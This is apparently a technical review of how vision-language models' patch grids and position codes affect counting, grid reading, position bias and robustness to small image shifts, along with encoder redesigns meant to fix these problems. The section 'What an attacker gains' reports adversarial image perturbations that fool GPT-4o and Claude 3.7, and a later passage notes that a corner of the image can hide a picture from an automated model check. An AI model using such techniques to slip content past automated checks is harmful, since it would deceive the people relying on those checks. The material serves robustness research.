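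The results for GPT-4o are a little weaker. The predicted periods of 14, 15 and 16 each had a p-value of 0.0001, but the predicted period of 17 had a p-value of 0.01. A test that tries many candidate periods will sometimes produce a value of 0.01 by chance, although the formula had predicted 17 in advance. On the 448-pixel canvas, a period of 21 also had a p-value of 0.0001, with a larger gap than 14, so the test on that canvas alone would not have identified 14. The main evidence is that the period grows with the canvas as predicted.

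### What an attacker gains

Hu and colleagues present this as a way to steal details that companies keep private, at a cost of roughly $10 to $50 per model. Those details are now less valuable because Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their resizing rules and visual token sizes, and OpenAI documents 512-pixel tiles for GPT-4o.

Knowing the preprocessing still helps with another kind of attack, in which someone changes an image faintly so that a model describes it as something else. Attackers usually use a transfer attack, developing these images on open models in the hope that they also work on a closed one. Hu and colleagues tried this on 1,000 images, changing no color value by more than 8 out of 255. An attempt succeeded if the model's description matched a wrong category chosen beforehand.

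| Share of successful attacks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowledge of the preprocessing | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

The attack becomes somewhat stronger and much more selective, since an image can fool one company's model and leave the other's mostly unaffected. The 8-point gain on GPT-4o is modest compared with the 36-point gap between the ordinary version of this attack and the better of two older methods. Most attempts on Claude 3.7 failed even when the attack was aimed at it. Both models are old, and attacks of this kind can weaken if the image merely shifts.

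Hu and colleagues suggest two defenses, randomly varying the preprocessing and computing patches with convolutional layers, but report no tests of either. If the convolutional filters overlap, an edge between two patches would fall inside at least one filter's window.

### Reading colors instead of counting cells

Lining cells up with patches can also help. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the image at 512×512 pixels and varied the number of cells from 3×3 to 64×64. The model had to write out the whole grid as numbers, using a key that gave each color a number.

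Complete VLMs began to fail at transcribing fairly small grids. With three colors, Gemini 3 Pro transcribed every 12×12 grid without an error, but only 47 percent of the 20×20 grids. GPT-5.2 transcribed 94 percent of the 12×12 grids without an error and none of the 20×20 grids. At 32×32, both models got about a third of the cells right, which is what guessing among three colors gives.

The errors could come from the image encoder or from the steps after it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues froze the encoders of two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the color of each cell from the encoder's output. For both encoders, the probe predicted every cell of the 32×32 grids correctly, while the full Qwen3-VL-8B was close to chance on 12×12 grids. The probe had an advantage because it had trained on 8,000 grids of exactly this kind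 and the full models had no practice, but its accuracy does show that the encoders' output preserved the colors.

At 32×32, each cell exactly fills one 16-pixel patch. As cells got smaller than that, the probe's accuracy fell unevenly, with a local peak at 48×48. There, three cells span two patches, so only every third column of cells straddles a patch border, compared with about two in three at 47×47. Counting rows as well, 44 percent of cells at 48×48 lie entirely within one patch, compared with 12 percent at 47×47. Zhang and colleagues found that the probe read cells inside a patch better than cells split across patches, which explains the peak.

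The result for the 64×64 grid is harder to explain. Each patch holds exactly four whole cells, yet accuracy was lower than at 62×62 or 65×65. Zhang and colleagues point out that every cell in the 64×64 grid touches a patch border, whereas the neighboring grids include some cells in the interior of a patch, which are easier to read. But by the same counting, nearly three quarters of the cells at 65×65 are split between patches, so the interior cells would have to be much easier to read for this explanation to hold.

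Some of the loss at 64×64 may come from the probe and not from the encoder. The probe stretches the encoder's 32×32 map of vectors to match the number of cells and applies one classifier to every position. At 64×64, the four cells in each patch get similar blends of the same few vectors, and the classifier has to tell them apart by small differences.

### How alignment can both help and hurt

The two results are compatible because the tasks need different information from each patch. A patch of a single color is the easiest to name, but it doesn't show where the next cell begins. The two effects also occur at cell sizes that barely overlap. Hu and colleagues saw drops with cells of 28 pixels or more, at least two patches wide, while the peaks in *Grid2Matrix* occur with cells no larger than a patch.

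*Grid2Matrix* may help explain why the counting fails. At 32×32, every cell edge falls between patches, and the probe still recovered every color. A complete list of colors is enough to locate nearly all the edges. If the same holds for the larger cells in the counting test, the encoder passes on enough information to count aligned cells, but the language model fails to use it.

Another finding by Zhang and colleagues points to a possible reason. On 6×6 grids, the complete Qwen3-VL-8B named 70 percent of the cells correctly with three colors and 82 percent with ten, although the probe did worse with more colors. They suggest that with few colors, many patches produce nearly identical vectors, so the model fails to keep track of its position as it lists the cells. The errors of both open models also tended to increase from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they listed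 the cells.

An aligned grid in the counting test has the same weakness in an extreme form. It has only eight kinds of patches, one for each color, while a misaligned grid has patches with many different color mixtures that could serve as landmarks. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but it would account for both results without assuming that the patch step destroys information.

### Colored squares and real screens

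Zhang and colleagues offer their grids as a stress test for tables, charts, forms and graphical interfaces. But most tables contain text, which makes a large difference. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) drew fifteen 15×15 grids twice, once with a dot or a hash sign in each cell and once with plain white or black squares. The table gives F1 scores for the filled cells, which penalize both missed and invented cells.

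| Model | Dots and hash signs | Plain squares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% |

On the plain squares, the models got 66 to 73 percent of all cells right. A blank answer would have scored about 73 percent, since on average only 60 of the 225 cells were black. When Levental printed a 0 or a 1 inside each square on three of the grids, Claude's F1 score rose to 80 percent and Gemini's to 86 percent, but ChatGPT's rose only to 51 percent. A test with plain colored cells therefore overstates how much difficulty at least some models have with an ordinary spreadsheet.

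A ruled table can't produce the case in which no patch contains an edge, because a dividing line one pixel wide always falls inside some patch. However, adding lines to Levental's squares raised Claude's score only from 29.6 to 32.6 percent, so lines don't solve the counting problem in general. Solid cells are also unlikely to align exactly by accident. In a 1920×1080 screenshot that the software has shrunk to 1456×819, they would have to measure a multiple of about 18.5 screen pixels. Heat maps and chessboards come closest to the test pattern because they consist of solid squares without lines. OpenAI lists chess positions among the things its models struggle to identify, but gives no cause.

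Studies with real screens haven't isolated the effect of the patch grid. *WildTableBench* (2026) asked models for the values of 2,489 cells in 50 images of real spreadsheets and mapped accuracy by each cell's position in the table, which gives little information about how the cell lines up with the patches. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved artificial icons across real screenshots and found regions where each model often missed them. These regions also predicted misses on real tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B hit 37 percent of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside its weak regions and 53 percent of those outside. Li and colleagues produced similar regions by leaving parts of the screen out of the training data. However, the icon positions they tested were 84 pixels apart horizontally and 48 vertically, too coarse to show an effect of the patch grid.

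An encoder that does better on colored grids doesn't necessarily make a better clicking agent, either. Zhang and colleagues compared two sizes of InternVL3.5. The larger model's encoder is much bigger and had a probe accuracy of 73 percent on 64×64 grids, against 69 percent for the smaller model's encoder. But on ScreenSpot, a benchmark for clicking on the right element, the larger model scored 81.0 percent and the smaller one 87.5 percent.

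Models released in 2026 have much less trouble with small print than with small squares. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked seven models to read random five-character codes on a plain background. In a 1024×768 image, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half of the codes when the capital letters were 4.2 pixels high, about a seventh of the height of a visual token. In the 64×64 grids, the probe could not reliably read 8-pixel cells. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that encoders keep much finer detail of print than of colored squares, perhaps because their training includes so much text.

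Vision-language models still count poorly. On the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 27.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7 percent. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra still cut images into a fixed grid, so solid squares can still line up with it. Neither *HumanSightBench* nor Vohra and Xu varied the size of a pattern relative to the patches, and it remains unknown whether the newest models still miscount when the two sizes match.

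## The same picture in nine positions

Moving a picture within the frame can change a model's answer even when it moves by whole visual tokens, which keeps its patch-grid phase the same. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such moves in *From Bias to Balance* (later revised as *Beyond the Vision Encoder*). They took 10,000 captioned web images from the LAION dataset and placed each among eight unrelated pictures in a three-by-three layout of 840×840 pixels. They then asked whether any of the nine pictures matched the caption, allowing only "yes" or "no". Each image appeared in all nine positions, which made 90,000 questions per model.

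Each cell is 280 pixels wide, or exactly 20 patches in Qwen2.5-VL, so in that model the picture lines up with the patch grid the same way in all nine positions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Place of the matching picture | Gemma 3 12B | LLaVA-NeXT 8B | LLaVA-v1.6 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 83.8 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
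| Top center | 83.1 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| Top right | 78.1 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Middle left | 85.1 | 58.5 | 71.0 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Center | 84.4 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Middle right | 79.0 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Bottom left | 84.4 | 55.2 | 65.9 | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| Bottom center | 82.9 | 63.9 | 72.4 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| Bottom right | 77.6 | 57.2 | 68.8 | 83.1 | 81.0 |

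LLaVA-NeXT varies most, by 22 points between the top center and the bottom left. Because this is a net change, the flip rate between those two positions is at least 22 percent. Gemma 3 loses about five points in the right-hand column. The two Qwen models are much steadier. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the 32B model's 1.6-point spread may be mostly noise.

LLaVA-NeXT missed 45 percent of the matches when the picture was in the bottom left corner, which makes that corner a good place to hide a picture from an automatic check by the model. The best hiding place differs from model to model. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on recognizing single objects and arrows at many positions, and found higher accuracy at the edges of the image than at the center. The nine-position results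 show no such general pattern, since the center is among the positions where Gemma 3 is most accurate.

Every layout contains the matching picture, so the right answer is always "yes", and a model that said "yes" to everything would score 100 percent. The table therefore shows how often a model says "yes", which depends both on whether it finds the picture and on its general tendency to say "yes".

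### Checking the encoder

Zhu and colleagues investigated whether the image encoder was the cause and concluded that it wasn't. In one experiment, they divided a layout into 400 regions, painted them white one at a time, and recorded how much each change affected the model's answer. Across 20 pictures per position, the influential regions moved with the matching picture. This shows that the model as a whole uses the right part of the image, but it doesn't isolate the encoder's contribution, because the experiment measured effects on the final answer.

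In the other, more direct experiment, they pasted 1,000 pictures onto a white background in each of the nine positions and compared the vectors that reach the language model with the vectors for the caption. The similarity hardly changed with position. However, a white background is easier to handle than eight competing pictures, and a single similarity score can miss changes that matter for particular questions.

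Zhu and colleagues therefore blamed the way the language model numbers the visual tokens. Xing and colleagues (2024) had also blamed the numbering, but held that tokens lose influence the farther they are from the question in the sequence. Since the image comes before the question, their account predicts the worst results at the top left and the best at the bottom right, which fits none of the five models. Zhu and colleagues argued instead that the numbering gives tokens unequal influence without any simple rule about distance.

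### How a VLM encodes position

A VLM encodes position in both its image encoder and its language model. Encoders commonly mark a patch's row and column with learned codes, rotary codes, or both. InternVL3 uses learned codes, adding a trained vector for each grid cell to the patch in that cell once, before the first layer. Qwen2.5-VL uses rotary codes, and Qwen3-VL uses both.

Rotary codes work inside attention. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, the network compares a "query" vector q made from i with a "key" vector k made from j. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) treats each vector as a series of number pairs and rotates every pair, like the hand of a clock, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because it rotates both vectors, only the difference between the two positions affects the result, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary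 Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, set out:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · R(pⱼ − pᵢ) kⱼ

Here p is a token's position and R is the rotation. Some pairs rotate quickly enough to distinguish neighboring tokens, while others rotate so slowly that they distinguish only distant ones.

The language model then needs position numbers for the whole sequence of text and visual tokens. InternVL3 numbers the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on, going through the image row by row. The Qwen models use multimodal RoPE (M-RoPE), which gives each token three numbers, for time, height and width. All visual tokens of one image share a time number, and their height and width numbers give their row and column. A text token has the same value for all three. M-RoPE rotates some of the number pairs according to the row, some according to the column and some according to time.

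Qwen2.5-VL assigns the slowest-turning pairs to the width axis. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the fastest of these turns by only 0.000178 radians per token, about a hundredth of a degree. If a query and a key match perfectly on that pair, moving a button one visual token (28 pixels) to the right lowers their score on it from 1 to cos(0.000178), a loss of about 16 parts in a billion. Moving the button from the first column to the last in an image 36 tokens wide turns the pair by 35 × 0.000178 = 0.0062 radians, about a third of a degree. The language model's width codes in Qwen2.5-VL therefore carry almost no information about where in a row a token lies.

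### Giving every visual token the same number

If unequal position numbers cause the bias, making them equal should remove it. Zhu and colleagues did this with Balanced Position Assignment (BaPA), which gives all tokens of an image the same position in the language model and needs no retraining. LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy rose from 65.0 to 96.4 percent, with all nine places within about half a point of each other, and Gemma 3's rose from 82.0 to 92.1 percent. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which had little bias to remove, fell from 82.5 to 81.3 percent, and its accuracy became slightly less even across the nine places.

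The rise in LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy is hard to interpret because the test has no layouts without a matching picture, where the correct answer would be "no". An edit that made the model say "yes" more often would also raise accuracy at every position and shrink the differences between positions. After a short round of further training, the effects on ordinary benchmarks were mixed. Qwen2.5-VL 7B gained ten points on school science questions but lost 1.6 points on HallusionBench, which tests for false statements about images.

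For an agent, the more serious worry is that equal position numbers may remove information it needs to locate things. Liu and colleagues made nearly the same edit to Qwen3-VL and asked it to draw boxes around objects described in words. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. They also tested removing the position differences only from attention between text and image, and only from attention among the visual tokens.

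| Qwen3-VL 4B: share of correct boxes | Original model, edited without retraining | Trained with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal position numbers | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| No differences between text and image | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| No differences among visual tokens | 16.3% | 85.9% |
| Neither | 16.4% | 86.2% |

The second row bears on the argument about unequal influence. If differences in how image tokens are numbered relative to the question distorted the answer, removing those differences should have changed the original model's scores, but its scores on general benchmarks also moved by less than half a point. Models trained without the differences drew precise boxes slightly more often (29.2 against 28.0 percent under a much stricter overlap rule), so the numbering may do some harm during training.

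The collapse in the third row shows that the released model relies on the numbers when it writes coordinates. The last column shows that a model trained without them found objects almost as well, though its boxes were less exact and only 23.9 percent met the stricter rule. Information about where an object lies must therefore reach that language model by another route, most plausibly the encoder's output.

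In the revised version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues changed both the diagnosis and the remedy. They now point to causal attention, which lets each token in the language model attend only to the tokens before it. Patches in the encoder can attend to each other in every direction, but once a visual token leaves the encoder, it receives nothing more from the parts of the picture that come later in the sequence. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about prompts with several images. It found that accuracy became much more even when the images could attend to each other in both directions, or not at all.

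The new remedy, AGCI, computes a summary of the whole image and mixes it into every visual token, so that whichever tokens the language model gives the most weight carry some information about the others. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a photograph and includes absent objects, AGCI raised the average accuracy of five models by 0.1 to 2.5 points. These small gains are more trustworthy than the large ones on the nine-place test, because a bias toward answering "yes" does not help on POPE. But POPE does not test whether accuracy is even across positions.

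### Mirroring the codes

Cui and colleagues tested the encoder's position codes separately from the language model's by editing one set at a time, without changing any pixels. In an image W columns wide, they gave the patch in column w the code for column W − 1 − w, as if the picture were mirrored. They then asked the model whether one object was to the left or right of another, and compared its answer with the one it gave when the image was actually flipped.

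Their main measure covers only questions that a model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image. In the three core models, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B and InternVL3 2B, mirroring the encoder's codes changed 83 to 95 percent of these answers, while mirroring the language model's codes changed at most 2.5 percent. The figures for Qwen3-VL 4B were similar, at 94 and 2 percent.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the small effect on the language-model side proves little, since the edit rotated no pair by more than 0.0062 radians. InternVL3 is the better test because the same edit rotated its pairs by an average of 0.32 radians (about 18 degrees). It still changed only 2.5 percent of the answers. Reversing the order of the visual tokens given to the language model, while keeping each token's number, also had little effect.

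When a question has only two possible answers, any edit that confuses the model will flip many of its answers. Randomly rearranging the encoder's column codes also changed many answers, even when the two objects stayed in the right order, but it changed 19 to 31 percentage points more when their order was reversed. Shifting the codes by half the image width changed 78 to 84 percent of answers. On What'sUp, a benchmark with four options (left, right, on and under), mirroring the codes changed 72 to 95 percent of answers to their mirror image. Random rearrangements rarely did this in the Qwen models. So part of the effect is disruption, but a large part follows the direction of the edit.

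In one side experiment, the Qwen2.5-VL models had to draw a box around an object described as being on the left or right. With the encoder's codes mirrored, they drew the box that matched the flipped image in 56 to 57 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 6 percent without mirroring. In another, the models read single printed words from mirrored codes. They got none right, but about a third of their readings began with the word's last letters in reverse order.

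The results suggest that the encoder writes horizontal location into the contents of the visual tokens, and that the language model reads it from there instead of from its own position numbers. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's column codes, accuracy on the left-right questions fell to 48 to 50 percent, which is chance. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) also supports this. It found patterns inside the language model that represent an object's location, and a linear formula based on the position codes explained at least 85 percent of their variation.

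This pattern has exceptions. Mirroring the language model's row numbers changed 4 to 12 percent of the core models' answers about above and below. Box coordinates in the released Qwen3-VL depend on its language-model codes, as the collapse to 16 percent showed. The safest reading is that the encoder largely determines which side a model places something on, while the language model's numbers help some models give its exact location.

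It also complicates the claim that position bias arises after the encoder. The tokens leaving the encoder contain location information, so the language model could treat a picture in the corner differently even if every token had the same position number. Fan and colleagues attribute the bias to another part, the small network between the encoder and the language model, because the features it passes on do not match the language model's vocabulary well. The nine-place test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

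### From 280 pixels to three

Moving a picture by a whole cell changes its position numbers by about ten but, in Qwen2.5-VL, doesn't change how it lines up with the patch grid. Moving it by three pixels leaves most of the picture under the same position numbers, because they count whole tokens, but gives every patch slightly different pixels. A model could therefore score equally well in all nine positions and still be sensitive to a three-pixel shift, so the steady scores of the Qwen models in the table are not evidence that they can handle small shifts.

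The uneven results also don't let us reliably predict the effect of small moves. Gemma 3 lost about 5.5 points between the center and the middle right, which are 280 pixels apart. If that loss built up evenly, a ten-pixel shift would lower accuracy by only a fifth of a point, but the test doesn't show whether it did. Accuracy might drop suddenly at some column or rise and fall several times along the way, and the one-pixel experiments with image classifiers found this kind of irregular behavior. Testing this would require moving the matching picture a few pixels at a time and counting the individual answers that flip.

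The test also measures only whether a model can tell that a picture is present, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent's click moves when its target moves. For agents, the large moves are most useful for showing whether a model notices a warning or a button less often in one part of the screen than in another.

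## Encoders redesigned to tolerate shifts

An encoder reacts to small shifts mainly because it samples the image at fixed places and attaches a code to each position. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several solutions. Some require training a new encoder, while others run an existing encoder differently, which is far easier for someone who already has a trained VLM. Most tests of these solutions used image classifiers, and none measured where an agent clicks.

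### Blurring before sampling

Many CNNs shrink their internal maps by dividing them into 2×2 blocks and keeping the largest value in each. Zhang pointed out that this combines two operations. The first takes the largest value around every position, which is harmless because the result moves with the image. The second keeps only every other result, which causes the aliasing. He therefore put a small blur between them, replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighborhood. The widest version uses weights in the proportion 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 both horizontally and vertically.

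The blur made ResNet-50 more likely to give two differently shifted copies of an ImageNet photograph the same label. The gain was 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the blur's width, whereas doubling the number of layers gained only 0.6 points. Accuracy on unshifted photographs also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was surprising because engineers had mostly stopped blurring when it seemed to hurt accuracy. Zhang left ResNet's first sampling step unblurred because blurring there would have required running the first layer at full resolution, which takes too much computation.

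A stronger blur can't eliminate all sensitivity to shifts. Chaman and Dokmanić showed that even an ideal filter, which removes every detail too fine for the coarser grid, leaves small differences between the sampled versions of an image and its shifted copy, which the thresholds in later layers can magnify.

Vision transformers are harder to fix with blurring. A CNN usually downsamples its feature maps by a factor of two at a time, but a transformer's patches are 14 or 16 pixels apart. Michaeli and Soudry note that a blur wide enough for that spacing would remove most of the fine detail in the image. In a screenshot, that detail includes the text.

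### Choosing the grid from the content

Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), avoids blurring. It relies on the fact that a one-pixel shift only swaps the odd and even positions in a row. APS adds up the squares of the values in each set and keeps the set with the larger total. The table shows an invented row of eight pixels before and after a cyclic shift.

| Row of pixels | Positions 1, 3, 5, 7 | Positions 2, 4, 6, 8 | APS keeps |
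|---|---|---|---|
| 3 2 3 2 3 2 3 6 | 3 3 3 3 (squares add up to 36) | 2 2 2 6 (48) | 2 2 2 6 |
| Shifted by one: 6 3 2 3 2 3 2 3 | 6 2 2 2 (48) | 3 3 3 3 (36) | 6 2 2 2 |

An ordinary network keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 both before and after the shift, so its result changes from 3 3 3 3 to 6 2 2 2. APS keeps the same four values both times, shifted by one place. Later thresholds therefore act on identical values, and the average over the final map is exactly the same. This follows from the design, so it holds even in an untrained network. The rule fails only when two sets tie, which Chaman and Dokmanić found to be very rare.

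Two teams brought the idea to vision transformers in 2023. With 16-pixel patches, the patch grid has 16 × 16 = 256 possible positions. Ding and colleagues find the set of pixels, spaced one patch apart, that has the largest total, then shift the whole image cyclically so that these pixels land on the top left corners of the patches. They also replace the usual position codes with small filters that slide over the patches, so that each patch's vector reflects its neighbors instead of its position in the image.

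Each network and its redesigned version were trained from scratch with the same settings. The redesign raised the small vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 75.5 to 76.4 percent and its consistency under cyclic shifts from 86.6 to 100 percent. Under the worst of 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels, the ordinary version classified 53.8 percent of a sample of 2,000 images correctly, and the redesigned version 76.2 percent. When the worst shift was chosen for a whole batch of 64 images instead of for each image, the ordinary version still got about 69 percent right, so which shifts cause errors depends largely on the image.

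In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) redesigned four more complex transformers that merge patches between layers or restrict attention to local windows. Each of these operations uses its own fixed grid, so each needed its own adaptive version. On ImageNet, consistency under cyclic shifts rose from 87–90 percent to practically 100 percent, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The redesigned networks processed 10 to 20 percent fewer images per second.

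Their position codes measure distances as if the left and right edges of the image were joined. In a row of four patches, the last patch is three places to the right of the first but also one place to its left, and both offsets get the same code. Tolerating cyclic shifts requires this, but it makes "left of" and "right of" ambiguous, which would matter to an agent reading a screen.

### One column leaves and another enters

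The perfect scores hold only for cyclic shifts. Shifman and Weiss object that the guarantee can fail when the crop moves by a single pixel.

Suppose the camera turns slightly, so that the 6 in the invented row leaves on the right and a 2 from the surrounding scene enters on the left. The row becomes 2 3 2 3 2 3 2 3. The squares of the values in odd positions now add up to 16 and those in even positions to 36, so APS keeps 3 3 3 3, whereas before the turn it kept 2 2 2 6. One pixel at the edge has changed every value the network receives. In a real photograph the outermost column is a tiny part of the image, so it can change which grid APS keeps only when two grids have nearly equal totals. Near-ties are probably more common among the 256 grids of a vision transformer than among the four of an ordinary CNN layer.

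Rojas-Gomez and colleagues had measured this gap themselves. Under crop shifts on ImageNet, their redesign raised consistency by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, to between 93 and 94 percent:

| Transformer | Cyclic shifts: ordinary | Cyclic shifts: redesigned | Crop shifts: ordinary | Crop shifts: redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 86.7% | 99.98% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| SwinV2-T | 87.7% | 99.98% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
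| CvT-13 | 86.9% | 100% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| MViTv2-T | 90.0% | 100% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

The redesign removed nearly all the label changes that cyclic shifts cause, but only 3 to 12 percent of those that crop shifts cause. An agent mostly encounters crop shifts, so the redesign would help it little.

Some designs do better on crop shifts even though their guarantee covers only cyclic shifts. One is an earlier CNN from Michaeli and Soudry's group that suppresses aliasing throughout the network. It failed on about a tenth of the images in Shifman and Weiss's nearest-picture test, compared with 41 percent for ConvNeXt-T, the network it is based on.

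### Selecting a crop before the encoder

Shifman and Weiss's own remedy leaves the encoder unchanged. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, scores every possible window of a certain size in the image with a fixed formula. It then sends only the highest-scoring window to the encoder, provided its eight neighbors score lower. If the image shifts by one pixel, that window moves with it and keeps the same pixels and score. The encoder therefore receives an identical input, unless the window has left the frame or a new one with a higher score has entered.

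The formula only has to pick the same window each time, so it doesn't have to find the main object. One of the two formulas multiplies the window's pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the products and keeps the remainder after a division.

The method comes with a bound. Let the image be n pixels wide, the window k pixels wide, and the largest allowed shift Δ pixels in each direction. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any window, an attacker who picks the worst shift fails with a probability of at least

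((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

The numerator is the number of windows, along one side, that every shifted version of the image contains, and the denominator is the number that at least one version contains. For a 224-pixel image, a 140-pixel window and one-pixel shifts, the formula gives (83/87)², or 91 percent. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the result falls to 42 percent.

A larger window keeps more of the image but weakens the bound, because there are fewer windows to choose from. With a 200-pixel window, the bound for one-pixel shifts would be 73 percent. The 140-pixel window that Shifman and Weiss chose contains only 39 percent of the image, which lowers accuracy. The table gives their results with the random formula.

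| Encoder | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, selected window | Label changes, worst shift of 1 pixel | Label changes, worst shift of up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.7% | 6.6% → 1.3% | 15.8% → 10.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 67.8% | 14.6% → 2.1% | 34.8% → 16.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.1% | 5.7% → 1.7% | 14.4% → 13.8% |

Redesigning DINOv2 cut the share of images whose nearest neighbor changed under the worst one-pixel shift from 38 to 5 percent. Shifman and Weiss say the redesign lowers accuracy by about one percent, which is roughly right for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. ConvNeXt-L lost more than five points, and the worst nine-pixel shift still changed its label almost as often as before.

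An agent could not discard 61 percent of a screenshot, since the button it needs might be in the discarded part. Trimming only 28 pixels from the width and height would keep nearly everything, but the bound would then be 76 percent for one-pixel shifts and 3 percent for shifts of up to ten pixels. The agent's software would also have to add the window's position to the coordinates of every click, which is simple. More fundamentally, the method handles only shifts by whole pixels. A half-pixel shift changes nearly all the values in every window, which changes the scores.

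### A transformer without aliasing

Software usually shrinks screenshots before they reach the encoder, so scrolling often shifts the encoder's input by a fraction of a pixel. Polyphase methods give no guarantee for these shifts either. After a half-pixel shift, every pixel is a blend of neighboring original pixels, so none of the candidate grids contains the original values.

Michaeli and Soudry designed the Alias-Free ViT by changing several parts of XCiT, an existing transformer. They treat the pixels as samples of a smooth, continuous picture and try to make every layer's output move exactly as much as that picture moves, including by fractions of a pixel.

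The new network replaces the single 16-pixel patch step with a short CNN that shrinks the image in several smaller steps. It applies a low-pass filter before each step, and because the steps are small, no single filter has to be very wide. The activation functions, which work much like thresholds, create detail too fine for the grid to hold, so the network enlarges each map before applying the function, then filters out the excess detail and shrinks the map again. It also scales all patches in a layer by one common factor, whereas an ordinary transformer scales each patch separately. It has no position codes. In a test on the smallest model, removing them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 70.7 percent.

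Attention required the most thought. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to turn its scores for pairs of patches into weights that add up to one, and this function breaks equivariance for fractional shifts. XCiT already used a different kind, cross-covariance attention. Suppose each patch has a vector of D numbers. The first number of every patch, taken together, forms a coarse map of the image, and so does the second, which makes D maps. The network multiplies two maps patch by patch and adds up the products. If the picture moves cyclically, both maps move together, so the same products appear in a different order and the sum stays the same. For fractional shifts the sum is unchanged too, provided that the maps contain no detail too fine for the grid. Michaeli and Soudry write this family of operations as

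output = Q · f(KᵀV)

where Q, K and V are three sets of maps computed from the patches and f is any function. The table of sums KᵀV does not change when the picture moves, so the network always mixes the maps in Q in the same proportions, and the mixed maps move with the picture. The drawback is that the mixing is the same everywhere in the image. In ordinary attention, the patch that holds a checkbox can draw directly on the particular patch that holds its label.

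A strict guarantee would also require polynomial activation functions. When Michaeli and Soudry tried these, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 70.4 to 65.8 percent, so they kept the usual function and accepted a consistency of about 99 percent. Even the strict guarantee would cover only cyclic shifts, with one idealized method of interpolating between pixels. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the larger of their two models.

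| Version of XCiT-Small | Not shifted | Worst whole-pixel cyclic shift, up to 6 pixels | Worst cyclic shift in half-pixel steps, up to 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

Michaeli and Soudry then ran two more realistic tests, comparing the alias-free network with the ordinary and polyphase versions, two transformers with some CNN-like features (CvT and Swin), and a plain vision transformer with more than three times as many parameters. The first test shifted the crop by up to six pixels in each direction, so an attacker could choose among 169 windows. The second moved the image by up to one pixel in steps of a sixth of a pixel, using ordinary interpolation. The alias-free network had the highest worst-case accuracy in both tests, and the plain vision transformer lost the most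 accuracy under crop shifts. The paper plots these results as curves without listing the numbers.

The alias-free network is slow to train. On the same eight graphics cards, the ordinary XCiT-Small took 69 hours, the polyphase version 98 and the alias-free version 487. Most of the extra time goes into repeatedly enlarging and shrinking feature maps, which current graphics cards do inefficiently.

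### Averaging over several grids

Averaging needs no new encoder. One runs the existing encoder several times with the patch grid in a different place each time, moves the results back into alignment, and takes the mean. Ercan calls this Phase Marginalization and applies it to networks that label every pixel of a photograph. For a pixel p and K phases, the averaged scores are

z̄(p) = (1/K) · [A₁(z₁)(p) + A₂(z₂)(p) + … + A_K(z_K)(p)]

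where zₖ is the map of scores that the network produces at phase k, and Aₖ moves that map back to the original position. With patches P pixels wide, the standard version uses four phases: no offset, half a patch across, half a patch down, and half a patch in both directions. Mirrored pixels fill the gap at the edges.

The main test used the DINOv3 encoder and Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken from a car. The score is mean intersection over union (mean IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, computed for each category, such as road or pedestrian, and then averaged.

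| Method | Passes | Mean IoU | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 52.90 | 20.8 |
| Copies shifted randomly by less than a patch | 4 | 53.00 | 83.6 |
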